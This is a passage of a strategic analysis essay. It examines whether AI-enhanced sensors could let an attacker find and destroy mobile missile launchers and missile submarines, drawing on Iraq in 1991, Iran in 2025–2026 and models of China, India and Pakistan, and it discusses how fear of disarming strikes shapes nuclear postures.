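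The operators could demand a higher confidence score before accepting a detection. If that cut the false targets from 100 to 10 but raised the number of missed launchers to 10, an army short of missiles might welcome the change, but a government attempting a disarming strike could not accept leaving ten launchers untouched. Repeated searches add to the work. If each hourly search flagged a new set of 100 trucks, analysts would have to rule out 2,400 in a day.

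Cross-checking with a second sensor reduces false alarms here, as it does with warnings of attack. If the second sensor had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, the pair would wrongly flag an ordinary truck about once in every ten searches. But each sensor also misses some launchers, so the share detected would fall from 99 per cent with one sensor to 98 per cent with both. An attacker that destroyed every launcher it found would then have a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 50, down from 61 per cent with one sensor. Good decoys would still fool both sensors.

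### Iraq in 1991

In 1991 Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and at coalition forces around Kuwait. *Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties, or individual flights, against Scud targets. Iraq still launched 88 missiles, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study of the campaign cited in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the pseudonymous newsletter writer secretaryrofdefenserock.

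Pilots reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. The survey found that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds, according to the US Department of Defense's *VII. SCUD OXIDIZER INCIDENTS*. Time reported that American commanders had said they destroyed 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq said the coalition had not hit any. UN inspectors later found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. A Pentagon spokesman conceded that the damage was less than the military had thought.

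Most of the pilots' errors were misidentifications, and modern radar images and recognition software would surely have prevented some of them. Scud crews also moved quickly and could be five miles from the launch site within ten minutes, which left a searching aircraft with 78 square miles to cover. The coalition did much better against fixed sites. According to the newsletter essay, the coalition destroyed or neutralised 64 known launch positions in western Iraq early in the war, but Iraq never tried to fire from any of them.

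Iraq's rate of fire fell from five launches a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards. The Pentagon credited the air attacks. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, but crews who fear aircraft overhead plausibly fire less often. Reducing launches this way is a success in a conventional campaign even if every launcher survives, but it would not be enough in a disarming strike, because the hidden crews could still fire later.

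CSIS argues that scholars have relied too heavily on the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers. It draws on Long and Green, who held that the stakes and the intelligence preparation in that hunt were quite different from those in an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. A government planning such an attack might prepare for years, and Israel's preparations against Iran were closer to that.

### Iran in June 2025

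Israel attacked Iran before dawn on 13 June 2025. About 200 fighters used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets in the opening attacks, according to *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The attacks killed many of Iran's senior commanders, including the head of its missile command. Israel had already smuggled attack drones into Iran.

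During its war with Iran, Israel gave several figures for the Iranian launchers it had destroyed. The lowest was 120, which CSIS gives as one third of Iran's pre-war force, implying a total of about 360. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed more than half and that military officials estimated roughly two-thirds. The figures differ partly because Israel announced the 120 on about the fourth day and the larger figures several days later. The wording may also explain some of the difference, because the officials' two-thirds included any launcher that Israel had "neutralised".

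The fall in Iranian fire is better evidence, because people outside the Israeli government could see missiles arrive. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in each later wave. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* puts the total for the war at about 500 missiles, and analysts have identified only 50 to 60 impacts.

Israel's control of the air made the hunt possible. It had been attacking Iran's best air defences since April 2024, and it destroyed more early-warning radars in the opening hours of the campaign. Its armed drones then stayed over the launch areas around the clock and hit some launchers shortly before they were due to fire. Iran had hidden many of its launchers in tunnels that the media call missile cities. The tunnels were safe, but Israeli aircraft struck the entrances and the trucks that came out. FPRI concludes that missile cities fail unless the launchers disperse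 early and have air defences to cover them.

Atashjameh doubts that such losses last. Iran builds many of its launchers on commercial trucks and trailers and makes their parts at separate sites, so it can replace them even during a war. Events eight months later somewhat supported that view.

### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The campaign was a good test of whether faster targeting is enough to disarm a country.

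The hunt for Iran's launchers seemed to go well at first and then stalled. By the second week of March, Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of them, only slightly more than the 60 per cent they had reported a week earlier. *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (Express Tribune, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, also cites two Western estimates of 60 per cent. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran was preserving its launchers by firing less and relying more on drones. Iran was still firing about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets in the Gulf.

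American intelligence estimates then moved the other way. In early April, Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026) relayed a CNN report that about half of Iran's launchers remained. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong". In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), a Washington Post story, quoted an American official who put the share at about 75 per cent. Days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times story, gave about 70 per cent.

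| When, in 2026 | Whose estimate | Share of launchers left | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israeli officials | 40% | The Express Tribune |
| 12 March | Israeli officials | about a third | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half | Middle East Eye |
| Early May | US official | about 75% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Early May | US intelligence | about 70% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

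These estimates are hard to compare because officials can count a launcher behind a blocked tunnel entrance as either out of action or surviving. If, for example, Iran began with 100 launchers and bombing destroyed 25, trapped 40 underground and left 35 free to fire, one official could truthfully report that 65 per cent were out of action and another that 75 per cent had survived. Once Iran cleared the entrances, it would have 75 available without building any new ones.

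Iran probably recovered some of the missiles that American strikes had sealed underground. American commanders were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea or China, so at many sites they tried to seal the entrances and left the missiles inside. By early May, American agencies judged that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. Officials cited in an earlier Philadelphia Inquirer story said Iran had also repaired some damaged missiles and assembled others that were nearly complete when the war began. In April, some officials had thought Iran could regain as much as 70 per cent of its pre-war missile arsenal, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

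Iran's recovery of buried launchers may not explain the whole rise in its launcher count between April and May. CNN's April figure may already have included some launchers that Iran could not reach, according to *Only half of Iran's launch systems and drones destroyed* (2026), Torre News' repost of the CNN story. If so, digging them out would not have raised the total. New launchers, earlier overcounting by the attackers and disagreement among analysts could each account for part of the rise. President Trump gave a far lower number for missiles, saying Iran had "probably 18, 19 percent" left.

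Months of further surveillance did not produce a firm count. American intelligence estimated in November 2026 that Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, but officials described the estimate as low-confidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Iran had roughly 2,500 before the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* reported in October that Iran had kept making missiles, so the figure includes new missiles as well as those that survived. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". Missiles in storage are harder to count than launchers, but a government planning a disarming strike would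 need to know about both.

The leaked estimates do not separate launchers found with AI's help from the rest, so they cannot show how much AI contributed. They do show that at least a third of the launchers survived very fast targeting by two of the world's strongest air forces against weak air defences. On the American estimates, most survived. The campaign also used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number the United States had left afterwards. India could not sustain a campaign on that scale.

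An attacker using nuclear weapons might be able to destroy more launchers than the Iranian case suggests, because nuclear weapons need less exact locations and can collapse tunnels that conventional bombs only block. But the attacker would be starting a nuclear war based on launcher counts like these.

### Models of an attack on China

Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power, so scholars have to model such an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, now at Tsinghua University, modeled simplified nuclear exchanges in which the Soviet Union attacked China in 1984 and the United States attacked it in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in that period and concluded that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence.

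Wu had made a similar argument in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, writing that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that it tries to keep an enemy from being confident of a completely successful disarming strike. In the 50-truck example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each truck would still miss at least one 92 times in 100, which might be enough to deter it. Wu added that the level of uncertainty needed depends on how much risk the attacker's leaders are willing to take.

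A model of this kind starts with the number of launchers and their state of alert, subtracts the launchers that the attacker is likely to find and destroy, and then subtracts the missiles that fail. Wu assumes that in a crisis China would move its mobile intercontinental missiles from their garrisons to underground sites. The attacker's sensors would have several chances to detect each launcher along the way. CSIS applied the detection probabilities from Wu's study to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force projected for 2035.

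In the 2025 calculation, none of China's silos survives an American attack. By 2035 two or three at most would survive, even if China filled its new silo fields with missiles already carrying warheads. Few mobile launchers survive in their normal peacetime posture. On high alert, at most 22 survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. That is fewer than one in five, since China had 124 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles in 2025, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), and the projected force is considerably larger.

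Thirty 425-kiloton warheads could kill many millions of people, but not all the warheads would reach a city. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis‑à‑vis China*, a study of American programmes that worry China, put the US homeland missile defence at 44 to 64 interceptors and assumed that it would fire four at each warhead. It could then engage at most 16 warheads. Even if it stopped all 16, which is optimistic, up to 14 would get through if CSIS's figures were right.

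Li and Wu also argue that the result depends much more on American intelligence than on the number of warheads either side has. As a rough example, if an attacker destroys 95 per cent of 100 launchers, five survive. Building 50 more launchers would add only two or three survivors, whereas hiding the original 100 well enough to cut the attacker's success rate to 85 per cent would leave 15. They follow American work on satellite radar that can detect moving vehicles through cloud. When they wrote, the United States had renewed its attempt to deploy such a system but had not yet succeeded, and the radar would lose sight of a truck that stopped.

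All of these results depend on detection probabilities that an outside scholar had to estimate, because any government that knew the actual figures would guard them closely. Modestly lower estimates could double the number of survivors, and CSIS's calculation already favours the attacker by assuming that American surveillance keeps improving. CSIS itself thinks such an attack would be dangerous. The United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia, its conventional missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and it could not count on controlling the air.

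### Indian aircraft over Pakistan

India could not count on that control of the air over Pakistan either. Israel had spent more than a year wearing down air defences that were old and poorly connected. Pakistan has a modern air force and Chinese-made air defences, and it has prepared for decades to fight India. If India had to win the air war first, Pakistan would have both the time and a strong incentive to disperse its launchers.

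Geography helps India more than it helped Israel. Tehran is about 1,500 kilometres from Israel, whereas India and Pakistan share a long land border and much of Pakistan's population and industry lies close to it. Indian drones would therefore spend more of their flight time over possible launch areas. Pakistan is also about half the size of Iran and has about a third as many launchers, if the 120 that CSIS counts as destroyed were a third of Iran's force. But the shorter distances also make it easier for Pakistan's fighters to reach the drones.

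Mountains and tunnels would hide launchers, but Iran's experience in 2025 suggests that tunnels poorly protect a force that stays inside until the bombing starts. FPRI expects North Korea, which has weak air defences and many underground bases, to conclude that it should disperse early in a crisis and make sure it fires first. Pakistan might also decide to disperse early, even if it did not want to fire first.

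Because Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, it is more vulnerable in the first hours of a surprise attack than its number of mobile launchers suggests. Iran did not have that problem because its missiles were conventional. The gap between the peacetime and high-alert results in the CSIS calculation shows how much a day's warning could help Pakistan. In a crisis that built up over a week, Pakistan could probably move enough warheads to close most of that gap, though doing so would alarm India.

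Even a very successful campaign against Pakistan's mobile launchers would leave India at risk of nuclear catastrophe. If India matched Israel's highest claim for its June 2025 campaign against Iran and eliminated two-thirds of 126 launchers, 42 would remain. If it eliminated 90 per cent, 12 or 13 would remain. Israeli and American defences are among the best in the world, yet a little over one in ten Iranian missiles landed in Israel. At that rate, the chance of stopping all of 13 missiles, one from each launcher, would be at best about one in four. The true risk could be smaller, because some Pakistani missiles might fail and some crews might never receive an order. But no Indian government could absorb even one nuclear impact the way Israel absorbed 50 to 60 conventional ones.

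### Chinese missiles and Indian trucks

China would find it harder in some ways to hunt India's mobile launchers, because its aircraft and drones would have to cross the Himalayas and then survive over a country twice the size of Iran. India could also keep its Agni-V launchers in the far south and still threaten Chinese cities.

Without aircraft overhead, China would depend on satellites to find the trucks and on missiles to hit them. It has many accurate missiles, but a ballistic missile needs roughly a quarter of an hour to fly 3,000 kilometres, and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 10 kilometres in that time. To hit the truck, China would need it to stay still or would need a way to send the missile a new location in flight. Because these missiles are much better suited to fixed targets, China could threaten Indian launchers that were still in garrison, but India could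 remove most of that threat by dispersing them in time.

### Losing launchers day by day

Pakistan could also lose its missile launchers gradually, without a disarming strike. In a conventional war lasting a week or two, India might destroy some each day while aiming at air defences, ammunition depots and ordinary artillery. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers in about four days, or 30 a day. At that rate, Pakistan's 126 would be gone in a little over four days. India is unlikely to match that rate, because Pakistan is better defended than Iran. The Israeli and American hunt in March 2026 also slowed sharply within two weeks, as the easy targets ran out and Iranian crews became more careful. But on the second day of a war with India, Pakistan's commanders would know only their losses so far and would have to guess whether the rate was about to fall.

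## Can missile submarines be found?

Missile submarines could survive a conventional war that destroyed a country's missile trucks, provided they were at sea before it started and nobody was following them. China and India have both built some, and Pakistan wants to put a nuclear cruise missile on its conventionally powered submarines. Some engineers expect AI to make submarines easy to find, which would deprive all three countries of their best hiding place for nuclear weapons. Most detailed studies contradict this, but they cover American, Russian and Chinese submarines, whose missiles have enough range for the boats to stay well away from an enemy. Indian and Pakistani submarines would have to go closer because their missiles have shorter ranges.

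### How navies search

Light and radar waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly search with sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener's position. However, a single listener learns only the direction of the sound and has to manoeuvre, or compare bearings with another listener, to work out the distance. Submarines are much quieter when they move slowly. Chinese navy researchers calculated how far away American equipment could hear submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific. The table gives their results, as reported in *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025).

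| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it also works against a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave. A navy can place silent receivers well away from the transmitter, which is easiest in its own waters.

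A submarine's steel hull also distorts the earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can measure the distortion from about a kilometre away. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so at six kilometres, the range some people claim for new quantum sensors, it is 216 times weaker than at one. Lasers currently reach about 200 metres down, according to CSIS's *Non acoustic Sub Detection Primer*, and clouds block them. Radar satellites can sometimes see the ripples a submarine's wake sends to the surface. Chinese researchers who simulated this found that the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, as missile submarines on patrol usually are.

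A submarine is much easier to find before it dives. Satellites can detect boats in port, and an enemy submarine can wait outside and follow one out to sea. The US Navy followed Soviet boats this way, and they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The usual defence is to search behind a departing submarine for any submarine following it, which the CIA called "delousing".

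### What AI can add

Sonar software classifies faint sounds as submarines or noise, and a large search may require a million classifications an hour. Even one false alarm per million would give crews 24 false contacts to investigate every day. Crews could make the software less sensitive, but they would then miss quiet submarines. Neural networks trained on recordings can improve this trade-off, allowing a navy to reduce false alarms or detect submarines farther away.

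Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites, lasers and new acoustic sensors. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement, and judged it incremental.

Seasonal changes in background noise can affect detection range more than a very good software upgrade. If sound weakened with the square of the distance, software would have to pick out a signal four times fainter to double its range. In the deep middle of the South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which by the same rule would change the range tenfold. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming seas will also change how sound travels and how well submarines can hide. Old recordings would then be less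 useful for training software.

AI can combine data from many sensors, such as a faint sound and a slight magnetic disturbance in the same place. The best methods need the raw data from each sensor, which is hard to send wirelessly underwater. Cables can carry it, but a navy can lay and guard them far more easily off its own coast than off another country's.

Uncrewed vessels could in principle follow submarines, but few could last a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over the pursuit to another nearby. Stefanick generously assumes that they could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, and estimates that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them. The Bay of Bengal, which covers about 2.2 million square kilometres, would need about 22,000 at the same spacing.

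Some experts still expect submarines to become easier to find. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argues that AI, drone ships and new sensors will leave them few places to hide. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats the tracking of American missile submarines as inevitable, though it concedes that uncrewed vessels still need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar. An Australian project described in ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and concluded that submarines' advantages were likely to disappear. Stefanick and Sanchez are more persuasive because they work out what the sensors would have to achieve, but they cannot rule out an invention nobody has thought of yet.

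Many of the striking published results come from calculations or simulations, including the Miyako ranges, the radar-wake results and estimates of the power a space-based laser would need to detect submarines. DW describes a Chinese team that aims to build a self-learning, three-dimensional detection network that would adapt as submarines change their evasive tactics, but the network is still a goal. The Guardian described a stream of Chinese announcements about submarine detection in 2025 and called much of it speculative. Published neural networks for sonar still do worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and Stefanick found no comprehensive study of how well they work in different places and seasons. Both problems would arise in detecting a missile submarine on patrol.

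The country hiding its submarines can use AI as well. Sensors in its home waters record the same stretch of sea all year, and those recordings make good training data for software that looks for intruders. Decoys can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

### How missile range sets the size of the search

Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of Chinese waters. Each attack submarine hears everything within 10 kilometres, moves at 10 kilometres an hour and never has a false alarm, and the Americans know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in. Two attack submarines could sweep a fifth of the area in 63 days. But the missile submarine is moving and may enter water they have already searched, so they would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. After 60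 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent.

If better software doubled the hunters' listening range, the Americans' chance of finding every boat within two months would rise to about 45 per cent. This would be a large improvement, but they would still be more likely than not to miss at least one, and China would be trying to sink the hunters throughout the search.

The search is much quicker if the boats have little room to hide, and that depends mainly on how far their missiles can fly.

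| | Missile submarines | Missile | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | JL-2 and JL-3 | more than 7,000 km |
| India | 3 | K-15 in service; K-4 in testing | 700 km; 3,500 km |
| Pakistan | none | Babur-3 (cruise missile), in development | 450 km |

### India's three boats

To threaten a city 500 kilometres inland, an Indian submarine armed with K-15s would have to come within 200 kilometres of the coast. On a straight coastline, it could fire from only about 135,000 square kilometres of sea. Two hunters like those in Stefanick's example could sweep that area in two weeks, and the enemy's aircraft would be close to their bases. The K-15 can threaten Karachi, a port, from much farther out, but it cannot reach Lahore or Islamabad, which are both 1,000 kilometres or more from the sea.

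An Indian submarine armed with the K-4 missile could reach any city in Pakistan from most of the Bay of Bengal, where it would be near India's own ships and aircraft. China would be harder to reach, and the submarine could hit Beijing only from the north or north-east of the bay.

India's newest boat, *Aridhaman*, has eight launch tubes, twice as many as each of the first two, according to the Arms Control Association. Each tube can hold three K-15 missiles or one K-4. Experts expect a fourth boat to enter service next year. The navy also has approval for two boats of the larger S5 class, which its chief called a technological leap in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *New S5-class subs a tech leap for India* (2026). Those two boats are probably many years away.

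India has little experience of patrolling with nuclear weapons. It announced its first deterrent patrol in November 2018. SIPRI thinks India may have begun peacetime patrols with warheads on board in 2025, but attaches "considerable uncertainty" to that judgement.

With three boats, India can usually keep one at sea. If an enemy had a one-in-five chance of following that boat, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was following India's whole force at sea when a war began. With a second boat at sea, the chance that both were being followed would fall to one in 25 if the two risks were independent. But as with missile trucks, two boats with similar machinery and routines would probably both survive or both be lost. A lone boat could also break down or miss its orders, leaving India with nothing else at sea to retaliate with.

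### China's boats, and its ships in the Indian Ocean

Delhi is about 3,500 kilometres from China's submarine base on Hainan Island, so China's missile submarines can threaten India without leaving home waters. To find them, India's navy would have to search the South China Sea with Chinese aircraft overhead, which it cannot realistically do.

American attack submarines are the main danger to China's missile submarines, and estimates differ on how easily they could find them. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's current class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. A Chinese source from the same decade said it was as noisy as the American Los Angeles class. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the boats were not loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. China is also adding protection,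 and announced in 2017 that it would spend 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

Graham and Singer's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a five-layer sensor system in the western Pacific that runs from the seabed to space. India is concerned that China could build a similar system closer to India.

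Chinese research ships work in the Indian Ocean. One released about a dozen underwater gliders there in the winter of 2019–20 to measure temperature, salinity and other properties of the water. The *Shi Yan 6* called at Colombo in 2023 and the *Xiang Yang Hong 03* at Malé in early 2024, both over Indian objections, and Sri Lanka barred foreign research ships for 2024. Oceanographers use such water measurements for ordinary science, but a navy can also use them to predict how far sound will carry in each season, and so where a submarine could hide or where a seabed microphone would pick up sound best.

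A survey does not track submarines, however. To track them in the Bay of Bengal, China would need a permanent sensor network, with cables to a friendly shore or buoys that India could remove. China could also send an attack submarine to wait off India's submarine base and follow a missile submarine as it leaves. The attack submarine would be thousands of kilometres from home and within range of Indian aircraft, so India would have the advantage there, as China does off Hainan.

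### Pakistan's cruise missile

Pakistan first tested the Babur-3 in January 2017. *Pakistan’s sea-based nuclear deterrent and its asymmetric escalation strategy* (Rej, 2023) identifies the likely carriers as Pakistan's French-designed Agosta submarines or the submarines it has ordered from China. The 2015 order is for eight diesel-electric Hangor-class boats, four built in China and four in Karachi (Hussain, 2026, *Pakistan welcomes submarine at Karachi Port*). The first arrived in June 2026.

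The Babur-3 has a range of 450 kilometres, so it could not reach Delhi, which is more than 800 kilometres from the sea. To strike Mumbai, which is on the coast, a submarine would have to leave Pakistani waters and sail about halfway there from Karachi, towards the headquarters of India's western fleet. Rej expects that in a crisis India's navy would most likely destroy any Pakistani submarine that made that trip. Diesel-electric submarines also have to raise a mast above the surface periodically to take in air and recharge their batteries, and radar can detect the mast. The Hangor has an additional engine that needs no outside air, but this extends the time between recharges to a few weeks at most, and only at low speed.

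The Hangors might also threaten India's missile submarines. Siow (2026), in *Pakistan rattles India with new Chinese-built stealth submarine*, writes that Pakistan is signalling it can again challenge India on its eastern flank, where India bases those submarines. A Hangor could wait off the base but could not follow a nuclear-powered submarine for long, because high speed would drain the Hangor's batteries within hours.

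### Would submarines calm a crisis?

After testing the Babur-3 in 2017, Pakistan's military said the missile would provide a "Credible Second Strike Capability". If it does, the missile should calm a crisis, because Pakistani generals who knew a submarine could still hit Mumbai would have less reason to fire early or disperse their launchers.

Rej doubts this, arguing that India could not find all of Pakistan's weapons in mountainous country, so Pakistan did not need submarines to protect its second strike. Rej thinks Pakistan instead wants the Babur-3 to back up the short-range Nasr. If Pakistan fired a Nasr at Indian troops, the prospect of another nuclear strike from the sea might deter India from retaliating massively, so Pakistan could threaten to use the Nasr with more confidence. Rej first made this argument in 2018, and India has since added sensors and software, which makes it harder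 to argue that Pakistan's land-based nuclear weapons need no backup at sea.

Rej's other objection, about ambiguity, still holds. Rej cites Christopher Clary and Ankit Panda, who point out that an Indian crew that found a Pakistani submarine would struggle to tell whether it had a nuclear or a conventional role. AI would not help much, because software might recognise a Hangor from the sound of its propeller but could not identify the missiles on board. If Pakistan armed two of its eight Hangors with nuclear missiles and India sank three at random to protect its aircraft carriers, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one was nuclear-armed. Pakistan could tell India which boats to avoid, but India could then use that information to track them.

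Putting the weapons on submarines would also loosen Pakistan's control over them, because the boats would have to sail with warheads already fitted to the missiles. Rej adds that a weapon meant to survive Indian retaliation is credible only if submarine commanders receive authority to launch it during a crisis. Pakistan could keep that authority ashore, but a submarine might then be unable to fire if its headquarters were destroyed.

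The Hangor submarine is not reserved for carrying nuclear missiles, and the Babur-3 missile cannot reach Indian cities from Pakistan's coastal waters. If Pakistan relies on them for its second-strike force, India's navy could unknowingly destroy part of that force in an ordinary campaign against submarines. Pakistan could avoid much of this risk with submarines used only to carry nuclear missiles and with longer-range missiles.

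## How fear of a disarming strike spreads among the three states

Even if India could not find most of Pakistan's launchers, Pakistan might act as though India could find them all. Many strategists argue that a state's belief that it is vulnerable matters more than whether it is. A government decides how many warheads to build and when to move them based on what it believes about its enemy's sensors, and usually only a war could prove those beliefs wrong.

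Chinese history gives the argument some support. Wu estimates that China could not have been sure of retaliating even in 2010. Yet its leaders kept a small arsenal and stored the warheads away from the missiles, apparently because they thought an enemy's doubts were enough protection. Pakistan may be the reverse case, since Clary and Narang thought India would probably fail to disarm it but still expected Pakistan to build and disperse more weapons.

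Beliefs do respond to facts, though. Kristensen and Korda attribute nuclear modernisation to several causes, including ageing weapons, corporate lobbying and the lack of arms control treaties, but they think the most important may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as adversaries improve their forces. Most planners would rather waste money and accept a higher risk of accidents than wrongly feel safe, so they prepare for what an enemy might be able to do. If belief matters as much as the strategists say, all three states should have changed their forces, even where no enemy could carry out a disarming strike.

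### What a worried government can do

| Response | How it protects the force | Effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads | The attacker has to destroy more of them | Steadying if they are well hidden; alarming if the rival thinks they are for a first strike |
| Disperse launchers | The attacker has to search for them | Steadying once they are hidden; alarming while they are leaving |
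| Mate warheads early | Nobody has to move warheads under attack | Fewer alarming convoys; more risk of mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the enemy's arrive | Discourages a surprise attack; a false alarm could start a war |
| Plan to fire earlier | The state uses its weapons before losing them | Shortens the time for diplomacy and gives the rival a reason to hurry too |
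| Delegate authority to launch | Retaliation does not depend on one headquarters | Discourages an attack on leaders; more people could start a war |

Several of these measures depend on mating warheads to missiles. A dispersed launcher with no warhead cannot retaliate, a missile cannot launch on warning if its warhead is in a mountain store, and a field commander with launch authority needs a mated missile to use it. A government that starts mating its warheads in peacetime therefore makes most of the other responses easier.

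The risk of delegating launch authority grows with the number of commanders who hold it. Suppose Pakistan gave that authority to the crews of its 24 Nasr launchers, and each crew had a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing wrongly during a crisis. The chance that at least one fired wrongly would be about 2.4 per cent, which is very high for an event that could start a nuclear war.

Launch on warning is practical only where missiles take a long time to arrive. An American intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes to reach China, so an alert that reaches Chinese commanders four minutes after launch leaves them about 26 minutes, although a missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner. A missile fired 700 kilometres across the border between India and Pakistan lands in about seven minutes. The same alert would leave three minutes, hardly enough time to consult a prime minister. India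 and Pakistan therefore cannot protect themselves from a disarming strike by copying China's warning system, which gives them more reason to act early by dispersing their weapons or mating warheads with delivery systems.

### China's silos

China has changed its forces more than either neighbour. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which don't need to be fuelled before launch, into its three new silo fields. They are "very likely intended" for early warning counterstrike, the Pentagon's term for launch on warning, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). SIPRI's press release for its 2026 yearbook, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), puts the number of loaded missiles in the hundreds, but the yearbook chapter repeats the Pentagon's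 figure.

China has been building an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda cite Pentagon reports that it has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then check the alert. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in rapid succession, a skill that launch on warning would require, according to The Washington Times (2025).

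Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that the missiles in the silos carry nuclear warheads, though some might during exercises. China may therefore be preparing to launch on warning in a crisis, after mounting tension during which it could bring the warheads out of storage. That would be safer than keeping the whole force ready every day, but a false alarm would be hardest to dismiss in a crisis.

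Silos are an odd choice for a government worried about whether its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, because an enemy can find them on commercial satellite images. CSIS calculated that they add little to China's second-strike capability unless China launches on warning. But they would force an attacker to use many more warheads. SIPRI assigns about 150 warheads to 320 of the silos. If the United States could not tell which silos were armed and aimed two warheads at each, it would use 640 warheads to destroy 150, and would still need others to deter Russia.

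Fear is not the only explanation for the silos. In a 2023 study for the US National Defense University, David Logan and Phillip Saunders tested six explanations against China's forces and writings. They found strong evidence for three: the wish for a secure second strike, for a "nuclear shield" to deter American intervention in a war, and for great-power status. The evidence was weak for bureaucratic politics, and weakest for the wish for nuclear superiority and for weapons to use in a regional war. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, also thinks China wants to secure its second strike and avoid coercion, especially over Taiwan.

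These motives are hard to separate because each would lead China to build a larger force. A parade, like the one in Beijing in September 2025 that included several new missile systems, serves status as well as deterrence. But infrared satellites and rapid-launch drills bring little prestige and increase the risk of accidents. They make most sense if Chinese planners fear losing their missiles on the ground. The planners evidently have the United States in mind, since the silo missiles have far more range than China needs to reach Delhi.

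### India's one armed submarine

India's stockpile grew from 180 to 190 warheads in a year, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). Kristensen and Korda place all of the roughly 12 deployed warheads on a single submarine making occasional patrols, though headlines about them could suggest that India had put nuclear missiles on alert along its borders. India's oldest missile submarine can also carry 12 K-15 missiles.

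K-15 missiles launched from a submarine on patrol in the Bay of Bengal cannot reach any large Chinese city. If SIPRI is right about the patrol, the first nuclear warheads that India has deployed in peacetime therefore do little against China, the country that worries it most. Institutional momentum explains the deployment better. India began working on nuclear submarines decades ago, and a navy that has built missile submarines has to put warheads on them at some point or admit that they serve no purpose. Once the K-4 enters service, the same patrols could threaten China.

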